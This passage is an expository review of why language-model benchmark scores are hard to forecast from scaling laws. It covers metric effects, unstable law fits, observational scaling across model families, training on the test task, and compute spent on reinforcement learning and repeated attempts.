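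This is good evidence that few of these abilities appear without earlier gradual improvement, but it leaves the forecasting problem largely unsolved. Wei and colleagues had already found that small models' loss improves on six BIG-Bench tasks while their scores stay near chance. They could not predict from the loss at what scale the scores would start to rise. They called scoring without partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", partly because it does not account for a sudden improvement in the intermediate steps of an answer.

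The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. A model that gets 90% of all steps right will get about 35% of ten-step answers fully correct if its errors are independent, but 90% if it gets every step wrong in a tenth of the answers and none wrong in the rest. Even a perfect forecast of accuracy per step therefore leaves a wide range of possible scores.

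Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets their random starting point, can fall into two separate groups on a task. The average over many seeds rises gradually, but a developer who trains one large model sees only one result. For many uses, only the all-or-nothing score matters, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong.

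### Probability given to wrong answers

A further problem with multiple-choice tests is that the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how a model's probabilities become a score. The first step takes the probability the model gives to the text of the right option, out of everything it could have written. The second divides this by the total probability of all the listed options to get the right option's share. The model earns credit if that share is the largest.

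A model's loss on the correct answer can fall even as the model goes from getting a question right to getting it wrong. Suppose it gives the right option a probability of 0.001, one wrong option 0.0008 and the other two 0.0001 each. The right option has 50% of the total probability of the four options, so the model answers correctly. After more training, the right option is at 0.002, the strongest wrong one is at 0.003 and the other two are unchanged. The loss on the correct answer has fallen by 0.69, a large improvement, but the right option's share is down to 38% and the model now answers incorrectly. This can easily happen because test writers make wrong options sound plausible, and a better model gives more probability to plausible text. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as compute grows.

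They measured the loss of predictability on 12 benchmarks with five families of models, none larger than 13 billion parameters. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the correct option. Dividing that option's probability by the total for all the options cut the share to about 40%, and converting to accuracy cut it further. The share fell in the same order for most other combinations of benchmark and model family.

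Using the Brier score instead of accuracy barely improved predictions. This is consistent with the 2023 result, where the same score made jumps disappear, because a smooth measure can still be hard to predict. The Brier score changes gradually, but it depends on how probability moves among the wrong options.

These movements do not cancel out over many questions. A right option with 40% probability is the most likely choice if the other three have 20% each, but not if one of them has 60%. The wrong options total 60% in both cases, so predicting their average is not enough. A forecaster would need a separate trend for each wrong option on each question, which Schaeffer and colleagues left for later work. They found that the probability on wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude at any given probability for the right one.

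However, their experiment measured correlations on single questions and did not test forecasts of whole benchmarks. Bhagia and colleagues' model ladders did not account for wrong options and still predicted MMLU scores to within a point, so the average effect of wrong options can be fairly regular among models with the same data and design. Wrong options cannot explain most of the ladders' ten-point error on ARC-Challenge, because the loss forecast was already inaccurate.

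### Tasks without a clean trend

Some tasks have no simple curve to find. Lourie and colleagues went back to the experiments of Gadre and colleagues, who had reported that benchmark performance scales reliably, and examined all 46 tasks one at a time. They looked for a close fit to a simple curve such as

score = a · exp(c·L) + b

where L is the loss on a sample of general text. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved in this smooth way. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, moved too erratically to fit, showed no trend at all, or stayed flat before rising suddenly.

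The trend also depended on the text used to measure the loss. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on C4, the collection of web text, and others on a broader collection called RedPajama. Developers who compare models trained on different data have to measure loss on the same text, and Lourie and colleagues tried both C4 and a set of code in 100 programming languages.

| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
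|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | Both sets of models follow the same curve | C4 models look much better |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | RedPajama models look better | C4 models look better |

Both columns show the same models and scores, and only the horizontal position of each point changes. A likely reason is that C4 contains little code. Models trained on it have a high loss on code even if they are good at English, so they seem to do surprisingly well for that loss. A developer choosing between the two datasets for a CoQA-like task could pick either one, depending on a decision that looks like a technical detail.

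Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks used in both Gadre and colleagues' experiments and a separate set called DataDecide. Although they measured every model's loss on C4, three of the tasks had different trends in the two sets. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one set and followed a clean curve in the other, though Gadre and colleagues' version of the test had fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the DataDecide models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. MMLU scores improved in both sets, but the trends differed in shape and amount of noise.

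The 39% result and the accurate forecasts from controlled runs seem to conflict because the researchers measured different things. Gadre and colleagues forecast an average over 17 tasks, in which irregularities can partly cancel out. Bhagia and colleagues used the loss on each benchmark's own correct answers, which is much more closely related to the benchmark score than the loss on web text or code is. They also fitted a logistic curve, which allows for a flat stretch followed by a rise. Lourie and colleagues count that pattern as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate.

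The choice of tasks also affects how often forecasts succeed. The successful forecasts mostly left out benchmarks that were noisy or too hard for small models, while Lourie and colleagues excluded none. Their 39% success rate is therefore too low for a careful two-step forecast on a well-chosen benchmark. It better reflects forecasts on tasks that nobody checked first, though it comes from one set of experiments with fairly small models. Lourie and colleagues recommend plotting the data for each new task and setup before relying on a fitted law.

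Even a clean trend in small runs can change direction or speed at larger scales. Suppose a model's error rate is 60% at 10²¹ FLOP and falls by 11% with every tenfold increase in compute. A developer who extrapolates this trend to 10²⁴ FLOP will predict an accuracy of 58%. But if the curve steepens at 10²² FLOP, so that each further tenfold increase halves the error rate, the model will reach 87%. Runs up to 10²¹ FLOP would show no sign of this change.

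In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proposed a formula for scaling curves that bend. It joins several power laws smoothly, with extra constants for the position, sharpness and size of each bend. The formula can describe a curve that rises and then falls, which a single power law cannot. But researchers need data from around or beyond a bend to estimate its constants, so the formula is more useful for describing a complete curve than for predicting new bends.

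### Unstable fits

Researchers also have to choose which runs to include, which formula to use and how to measure the gap between the curve and the data. The corrected Chinchilla law shows how much these choices matter. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the errors in the original constants to rounding and an optimizer that stopped too soon.

The published paper gave the exponent for training tokens as 0.28, but its source files contain a more precise value, 0.2849. At 1.4 trillion tokens, using the rounded exponent makes the data term, B/T^q, 15% larger. This raises Chinchilla's predicted loss by about 0.02, slightly more than doubling compute would lower it under the corrected fit.

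The optimizer, the program that searches for the best constants, stopped early because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them. With more than 400 runs, averaging made each improvement look over 400 times smaller, small enough to trigger the program's stopping rule. The same mistake made the results look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own range is about 50 times wider.

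This exponent matters because it determines how to divide compute between model size and data, which *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes as the core question of scaling laws. A developer with 1,000 times more compute would make the model 23 times larger using the original value, but 34 times larger using the corrected value of 0.513.

Besiroglu and colleagues chose to leave five runs out of their main fit because the formula describes such runs badly. The five had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and some of their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar compute. Even without them, the estimate of the constant B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. A larger B can offset a larger exponent, so very different constants can produce curves that nearly match within the range of the data and diverge only beyond it.

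More data does not help if the method is biased. Another common way to find the best model size is to train models of several sizes with the same compute, fit a parabola to their losses and take its lowest point. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found that this gives the wrong size even on artificial data with no noise, because a parabola is symmetric and the real curve is usually steeper on one side. From the published data for Llama 3, they estimated that the method had made the model too small, wasting about $1.4 million of compute. This is a modest error for a run of that size, but they found larger ones in simulations of models that handle several types of data.

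The small runs can also differ in ways that look unimportant. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' finding that most extra compute should go into a larger model. They then corrected how they counted the computation in the model's last layer, how long they spent raising the learning rate at the start of training, and how they tuned the optimizer at each model size. With these changes, their results agreed closely with Chinchilla's.

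Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, tested how much the choice of formula affects predictions of loss. They took five published sets of language-model runs, held out roughly the 10% with the most compute, and fitted several formulas to the rest. They repeated each fit 200 times on random resamples of the remaining runs. These are the median errors for three older formulas, as approximate percentages of the loss:

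| Runs | Chinchilla formula | Version that allows for repeated data | Version with an upper limit on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 2.3% | 1.9% | 6.7% |
| Gadre and colleagues | 3.7% | 2.4% | 12.1% |
| Porian and colleagues | 9.8% | 8.3% | 11.2% |

The choice of formula changes the error by a factor of three or more on two of the datasets. The choice of small runs also matters. On the data from Porian and colleagues, the middle formula's error ranged from 2.3% to 12.5% across the resamples, although the large runs being predicted stayed the same. A developer normally has only one set of small runs and cannot tell whether it happens to give an accurate prediction.

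Bryant and Liu also propose a formula of their own:

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h)

Here L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and h adds up the effects of a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting, which happens when a large model memorises a small dataset. When h is small, the formula behaves much like Chinchilla's. When h is large, the loss levels off at L₀, whereas in Chinchilla's formula it rises without limit. Across language models and three other kinds of model, Bryant and Liu's formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 comparisons, including comparisons with a broken power law. In those 16, the best competing formula's error was typically about 1.5 times as large. Bryant and Liu's formula has eight constants to fit, compared with Chinchilla's five, but the held-out runs suggest that the extra ones help. They tested only loss, so their results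 do not show whether the formula would improve forecasts of benchmark scores.

Readers often cannot check how much a published law depends on such choices. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that most omit details needed to reproduce the results.

### Proposed repairs

Continuous metrics have been the most successful remedy so far. Edit distance, the Brier score and the probability of the right answer can all show progress while accuracy is still at chance, so they help to distinguish tasks on which models are slowly improving from tasks on which they are stuck. But a developer who wants to predict accuracy still has to convert the forecast into accuracy, and the conversion can be inaccurate if errors cluster or the model gives high probability to wrong options. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that a careful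 choice of metric can reduce irregular scaling but cannot eliminate it.

Another approach is to group questions by difficulty. Suppose half the questions on a benchmark are easy and half are hard, and each half follows its own logistic curve, with midpoints at −4 and 4 on a scale of model ability. As ability rises from −1 to 1, the overall score rises only from 48% to 52%, because models already get nearly all the easy questions right and very few of the hard ones. Extending that trend in a straight line to an ability of 6 predicts 62%, but the true score is 94%. Fitting the two halves separately would reveal the hard questions' curve as soon as models solve a few of them.

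OpenAI grouped HumanEval problems this way in its GPT-4 forecast. Grouping made the scores noisier because each group had only about 25 problems. A score of 50% on 25 problems has a standard error of ten percentage points. Grouping also doesn't help with problems that no small model can solve.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to use small models that still score at chance to predict when larger models would start to improve. They finetuned the small models, training them briefly on examples of the task. Finetuned models start to improve at a smaller scale than ordinary ones, and more examples lower that scale further. Snell and colleagues measured how the starting point changes with the number of examples and used this to estimate where it would be with almost none. They tested the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and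 GSM8K, on which larger models were already known to succeed. In some cases it correctly predicted whether models with up to four times as much compute would score above chance. This is a much smaller extrapolation than the 80- and 200-fold ones of the model ladders, and the method needs enough examples of the task to train on.

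## Scaling laws fitted across many developers' models

An observational scaling law is a curve fitted to the scores of models that many developers have already published. People outside the AI companies can fit one, even though they cannot train a series of small models of increasing size on a company's own data. The method costs very little and covers a wider range of compute than any single developer's models. But it is hard to tell which of the many differences between the models caused a higher score.

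### Predicting scores from compute alone

David Owen of Epoch AI tested the simplest version in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024). Owen took models of eleven designs, spanning five orders of magnitude of training compute, fitted curves to the smaller ones and predicted the scores of models with about ten times as much compute. The basic formula was

score = σ(a + b · log F)

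Each task has its own a and b. For each task, Owen's best curves used the same a and b for every developer's models, as Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) note in *Sloth*.

The predictions were off by about 6 points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench. The typical error on individual BIG-Bench tasks was about 18 points, which is too large for most practical purposes.

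Averaging helps partly because errors on different tasks cancel out. If the errors were independent, averaging 23 tasks would shrink an 18-point error to 18/√23, or about 4 points. The actual error of 6 points suggests that the tasks share some of their error, although the comparison is rough because the single tasks came from the whole of BIG-Bench. Averaging over tasks does not remove shared error, which occurs when a model is better at everything than its compute implies.

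An average over many tasks also tends to rise more smoothly than the score on any one of them. Suppose 40 tasks each jump from 0% to 100% at some level of compute, with the jumps spread evenly on a log scale between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody could predict when a given task will jump from the scores of smaller models, which are all zero. But the average rises by 25 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute.

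A model's accuracy on a single task is easier to predict when part of its own training record is available. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on public checkpoints to predict later accuracy from earlier accuracy and token-level losses. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic scaling laws.

### A capability scale shared by all developers

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, addressed the shared error by relating compute to a measure of general capability, and that measure to the score. They started with a table of scores for 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes, such as the Llama 2 models with 7, 13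 and 70 billion parameters.

They then reduced the eight columns to three with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, then further sums that capture as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first component, S₁, is roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmarks and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mostly coding. Together the three account for about 97% of the variation.

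Within each family, S₁ rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S₁ = a_f + b_f · log F

The constants a_f and b_f describe how efficiently family f turns compute into capability. The line explains more than 90% of the variation within a family. However, many families have only three to five models, and a straight line can easily fit so few points.

The last step links capability to a new task with a logistic curve:

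accuracy = σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + v)

The weights are the same for all families, so every model with a score on the new task helps estimate them. In a hypothetical example with only S₁, family B is more efficient than family A, and both follow accuracy = σ(2(S₁ − 1.5)) on the new task.

| Compute F (FLOP) | S₁, family A | Accuracy, family A | S₁, family B | Accuracy, family B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
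| 10²² | 0.0 | 5% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 10²³ | 1.0 | 27% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10²⁴ | 2.0 | 73% | 2.5 | 88% |

The six models lie on one curve when plotted against S₁ but on two separate curves when plotted against compute, where a single curve through all of them would be wrong for both families. A model in family A would need 3.2 times as much compute as a model in family B to match it. Ruan and colleagues use this conversion to express every model's capability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

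They tested the method by fitting it to the 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicting the performance of the other 30. The tasks included four from BIG-Bench that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of that level and left GSM8K out of the capability measure, because the predictions would otherwise have been too easy. The predictions were accurate even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance, and much better than predictions from compute alone.

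Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024, so results from later models could not influence them. By September they had results for 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the formulas still predicted scores well. The researchers also predicted GPT-4's performance on two collections of agent tasks, which require a series of actions, from models that scored at least 10 points lower. These predictions were accurate too, but were tested on only one or two held-out models per collection.

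In these tests, Ruan and colleagues placed each model on the capability scale using its actual scores on the standard benchmarks, so the model already had to exist. They showed that a strong model's score on a new task can be predicted from its other scores. An outsider who wants to forecast how next year's models will perform must also predict their capability, which brings back the problem of differing efficiency.

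A capability measure can still be much more useful than size or compute for comparing existing models. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) used one to describe how well models built from text-only models answer questions about images. Across two model families, replacing parameter count with capability cut the fit's average error by 77%.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the first principal component is largely a stand-in for model size. Principal component analysis also treats measurement error as ability, so the components overfit the benchmarks in the table. Kearns's alternative, which lets size influence several abilities and allows for error in each score, predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original table more accurately. *AI Cartography* (2026) likewise found that the general factor behind leaderboard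 scores rises most steadily with size, while several benchmark-specific factors hardly rise at all.

The method also needs an almost complete table of scores, which public data rarely provide. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but 77% of the table's cells were empty. Some benchmarks had scores for only two models, too few to fit a separate curve. A method designed to fill gaps did better on this table, though according to the paper, Ruan and colleagues' approach is better suited to predicting a strong model's scores from those of weaker models.

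### Predicting the larger models in a family

Sloth, the method of Maia Polo and colleagues, tries to predict a model that does not exist yet. It assumes that a few skills determine all benchmark scores and that each skill grows with model size and training data:

skill = a_f + b₁ · log N + b₂ · log T + b₃ · log N · log T

Families share the same slopes and differ only in their starting level a_f, so one small model is enough to estimate a_f for a new family. In the invented example, the smallest model in family B has a capability of 0.5. Using family A's slope of 1 per tenfold increase in compute, the predicted capability at 10²⁴ FLOP is 2.5 and the predicted accuracy is 88%. If family B's true slope were only 0.7, its capability would be 1.9 and its accuracy 69%. The prediction therefore depends heavily on whether families share a slope.

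Keeping model size (N) and training data (T) separate also matters, because two models trained with the same compute can differ in both and end up with quite different skills. In the three-skill version, reasoning depended mainly on size, while knowledge depended strongly on both size and data. Instruction tuning greatly improved the instruction-following skill but had mixed effects on the other two.

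Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks. They hid the scores of all but the smallest model in a family, predicted the hidden scores, and repeated this for each family in the test. Sloth often had lower errors than its competitors, which included adaptations of the methods of Owen and of Ruan and colleagues. On some benchmarks, a version of Sloth with the same starting level for every family did almost as well. The more flexible versions learn the shape of the final curve with a neural network, which may not extrapolate well to models unlike those in the data.

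### The best score a compute budget can buy

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer can reasonably hope for with a given amount of pretraining compute. The average score is a poor answer because hundreds of people may download the same pretrained model and train it further, with very uneven results. The weak versions have the same pretraining compute as the strong ones, and they pull the average far below what a competent team could achieve.

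The highest score is a poor answer too, because it depends on luck and on the number of attempts. Suppose scores at some level of compute follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 100 models will be about 25 points above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 32 points above it, even if nobody's methods have improved. A single suspicious model can also set the record. One version of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next-best version scored 36%.

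Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the 98th percentile of model scores at a given level of compute. In the bell-curve example, this is about 21 points above the average however many models there are. They used a logistic curve in log F that can only rise, and fitted it by minimizing a total penalty. A model above the curve adds 0.98 times its distance from the curve to the penalty, and a model below adds 0.02 times its distance. The total is lowest when about 2% of models lie above the curve.

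Their data came from about 5,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models that closed in March 2025. They tested roughly 2,000 more themselves, with releases up to March 2026. These are the estimated boundaries at 10²⁴ FLOP for the leaderboard's six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 83% |
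| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning puzzles | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic questions | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in MATH | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

To test whether the boundary changes over time, they divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, fitted the boundary to one period and checked it on the next. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of newer models under the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A two-point shortfall would mean that 4% of models scored above the boundary, twice the intended 2%. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The checks covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so they did not test extrapolation to larger models.

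The boundary for MATH Level 5 moved the most, and newer models exceeded the old one more often than intended. MATH scores rose mainly for models trained with a lot of compute, while smaller models showed little sign of a general improvement. The IFEval boundary shifted in the same direction, but less, in the earliest comparison. On the other benchmarks, the old boundaries generally held for the models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves.

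A second analysis used model size instead of compute. Between the start and end of the data, the estimated boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens uses about 10²⁴ FLOP, for which the table gives only 54% on MATH. The table combines models from different periods, so a developer who relied on it for a new model could have set its target far too low.

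Pretrained models are already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval, where later training raises scores much more. Scores also tracked compute less consistently in other sets of models. On an older version of the leaderboard, more compute eventually improved scores little or not at all on every benchmark except MMLU. Among leading companies' models, the GPQA boundary rose clearly with compute, but MATH Level 5 and a set of practice problems for a math competition showed no such pattern.

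### Newer models have more compute and better methods

Compute and training methods have advanced together over time, so a curve fitted to compute alone can overstate the effect of compute by including gains from better methods. Suppose that over two years developers increase compute tenfold, which adds 0.8 to the log-odds of a correct answer, and improve their methods, which adds another 0.7. (The log-odds of a score s are ln(s/(1 − s)), and using them turns a logistic curve into a straight line.) A forecaster who compares only compute and scores will conclude that a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5. For a model that starts at 50%, this predicts a score of 82% after the next tenfold increase, but the score would be 69% if methods stayed the same.

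The combined estimate works only as long as compute and methods keep improving at the same relative pace.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these effects with MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Their formula is

ln(s/(1 − s)) = a + b · log F + period + developer + remainder

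The period term measures how much all developers improved over time, and the developer term measures each developer's lasting advantage. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the log-odds. Models from the last period scored as well as models from the first period trained with 7.5 times as much compute. Compute explained about a third of the variation between models, and nearly half remained unexplained by compute, period or developer. Even within one developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

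The factor of 7.5 depends heavily on which models are in the sample. The published coefficients for 122 models from major developers imply a factor of only 2.2. Splitting those models at the median compute gives 1.7 for the lower-compute half and 51 for the higher-compute half. Each half has 61 models, and the effects of compute and date are hard to separate in samples that small. This matters for measuring algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed for a given capability.

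Mertens and colleagues have stronger support for their conclusion that compute explains most of the improvement in the very best models, because compute grew so much. They put Llama 2's largest model at 10²³·⁹ FLOP and GPT-4.5 at 10²⁷·⁶, an increase of about 5,000 times.

### Uncertain compute and unpublished models

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate. If it is ten times too high, compute contributed 2.1 to the rise in log-odds between the two models instead of 2.9. GPT-4.5 also appears unusually inefficient in the fit, which an overestimate of its compute would partly explain. When Mertens and colleagues left out the 16 models whose compute figures came from this source, compute was still the main driver of progress at the frontier.

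Random errors in compute estimates also flatten the fitted curve, because they spread the models out horizontally without changing their scores. If the true compute of a set of models has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude and the estimates have errors of half an order, the slope of a straight-line fit will be only 80% of the true slope.

Some compute is not counted at all. Microsoft's Phi models looked far more efficient than others in Ruan and colleagues' data, probably because Microsoft used other models to write some of Phi's training text, and the total for Phi leaves out that computation. Mertens and colleagues estimate that small developers would need 61 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same results. The same omission may explain part of this advantage.

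Developers also choose which models to release and which scores to report. A company that spends heavily on a disappointing model may never publish it, so outsiders see too many successes among expensive models and overestimate how reliably compute improves scores. Kearns cites evidence that selective reporting by commercial developers distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Fitting the upper boundary reduces the influence of weak models, but it can't show how well an unpublished method would have done. Zhang and colleagues warn that the true boundary could be higher if some strong approaches are rare in their data.

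### Training on the test task

Many developers now include questions and answers in their pretraining data, or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. The model trains on questions similar to those in the test, not on the test questions themselves, as it would in cheating or accidental leakage.

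Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and split them at November 2023, when developers were beginning to report such practices. They fitted

score = r + α · max(0, log F − c) + θ · (1 for newer models, 0 for older ones)

Here r is the score from guessing, c is the point where models start to beat guessing, and θ is how much higher newer models score than older ones with the same compute. This difference was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

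They propose correcting for this by training every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved greatly and newer ones much less. The remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also checked whether practice could create such a gap. They trained some copies of the older models on the same questions, and these gained an advantage over the untrained copies much like that of the newer models. Giving all the copies further practice removed the advantage. The researchers also changed the format of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Newer models had no clear advantage with ranked classification, which compares the answer texts, but they outperformed older ones in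 the multiple-choice format. This suggests that the newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, without necessarily knowing more.

After the correction, models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21. Qwen 1.5 no longer looked more efficient than Llama 2 or Pythia, an older family that had scored no better than chance. The apparent improvement since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of its uncorrected size. Training on the test task could therefore explain much of the difference in efficiency that Ruan and colleagues measured between model families.

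Scores also became easier to predict from compute. Among the older models, a straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before the extra training and 95% after 64,000 practice examples. The compute at which models began to beat chance fell from about 10²² FLOP to 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Controlled experiments support the view that training on test-like data can look like greater compute efficiency. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selected pretraining text that resembled a set of benchmarks. Matching the resulting scores on those benchmarks with existing selection methods took 1.8 to 2.8 times as much compute. Selecting text for a single benchmark often lowered scores on others.

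The correction can remove real differences as well as misleading ones. If a newer model is better at mathematics because its developer found better training data, training every model on 600,000 mathematics problems may hide that improvement, even though it matters to anyone using the model as released. Corrected scores are better for comparing what models could learn with equal preparation, and uncorrected scores are better for comparing what they can do now.

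*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends making this extra training a standard part of testing. The training makes each test more expensive and requires enough suitable data, which many tasks lack. Evaluators must also be able to train the models, but most leading companies do not release their models' parameters.

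## Compute spent after pretraining and while answering

Pretraining compute predicts benchmark scores less well than it used to, because developers now raise scores in ways that don't add to pretraining compute. They train models further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. They let models write long chains of reasoning before answering, try again after a failure, and use tools such as a Python interpreter. They also raise scores through distillation, training a small model on text written by a larger one.

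The compute spent on an answer can vary greatly while training compute stays the same. A.X K2 has 33 billion active parameters, so at about 2 operations per active parameter per token, a 1,000-token answer takes about 6.6 × 10¹³ FLOP. A 100,000-token answer takes a hundred times as much, or about four billionths of the model's pretraining compute.

### Reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on measuring how performance rises with reinforcement learning. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour.) Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Every 100 steps,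 the researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They fitted

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (F_mid/F_RL)^B)

F_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning alone. R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling the run approaches, F_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The curve is again a logistic function of the logarithm of compute.

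In the largest run, B was about 1.7. At that value, a tenth of F_mid yields 2% of the possible gain, F_mid yields half, and ten times F_mid yields 98%, so nearly all the improvement falls within a hundredfold range of compute. Pretraining levels off much more gradually, since each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor.

That run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the logistic curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, which gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the score leveled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same results put the ceiling at 100%. When they started the fit at 5,000 hours instead, the power law's ceiling dropped to 74%, while the logistic curve's didn't change. They also extended a curve fitted on 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000 for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and the results stayed close to it. These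 extrapolations are short, by factors of two and about three, compared with 80 and 200 for the model ladders.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer reasoning slowed early gains but raised the ceiling, so a developer who stopped early would have picked the wrong setting. The curve also can't predict a breakdown. The researchers' first recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the model's answers were hitting the length limit.

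Each fit applies to one model and one set of training problems, and predicts performance on held-out problems from that set. Predicting a benchmark score requires a further step. Khatri and colleagues found that scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, also rose steadily in their largest runs. But in runs that used fewer problems per update, benchmark scores stopped improving while performance on the held-out problems was still rising.

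### Learning from a larger model

Distillation makes a small model look more efficient than it is, because the model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train and run its teacher. Before reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues trained their model on worked examples of reasoning, making about four passes over about 8 billion distinct tokens, for a total of 32 billion. By the 6NT formula, this took 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. If a model the size of the largest Llama 3 had generated the examples, that would have taken another 2 × (405 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, about four times as much. Training the largest Llama 3 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

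It isn't obvious how much of the teacher's training compute to count toward a student model. Counting all of it toward one student would make that student's compute look absurdly high, especially if the teacher has many students. Leaving it out makes the student look more compute-efficient than it is, as with Microsoft's Phi models.

Distillation can also distort the slope of a scaling law, because the largest models usually have no larger teacher to learn from. Suppose that without distillation a model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 40% and one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 80%, a gain of 20 points per tenfold increase in compute. If distillation lifts the small model to 50%, the apparent gain falls to 15 points, and a forecaster will underestimate how much scores improve with more pretraining compute.

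### Repeated attempts

For tasks that a model can already solve with enough effort, spending more compute on answers is often cheaper than more reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*. The simplest way to spend it is to try again. If p is the chance of solving a question in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore

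success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

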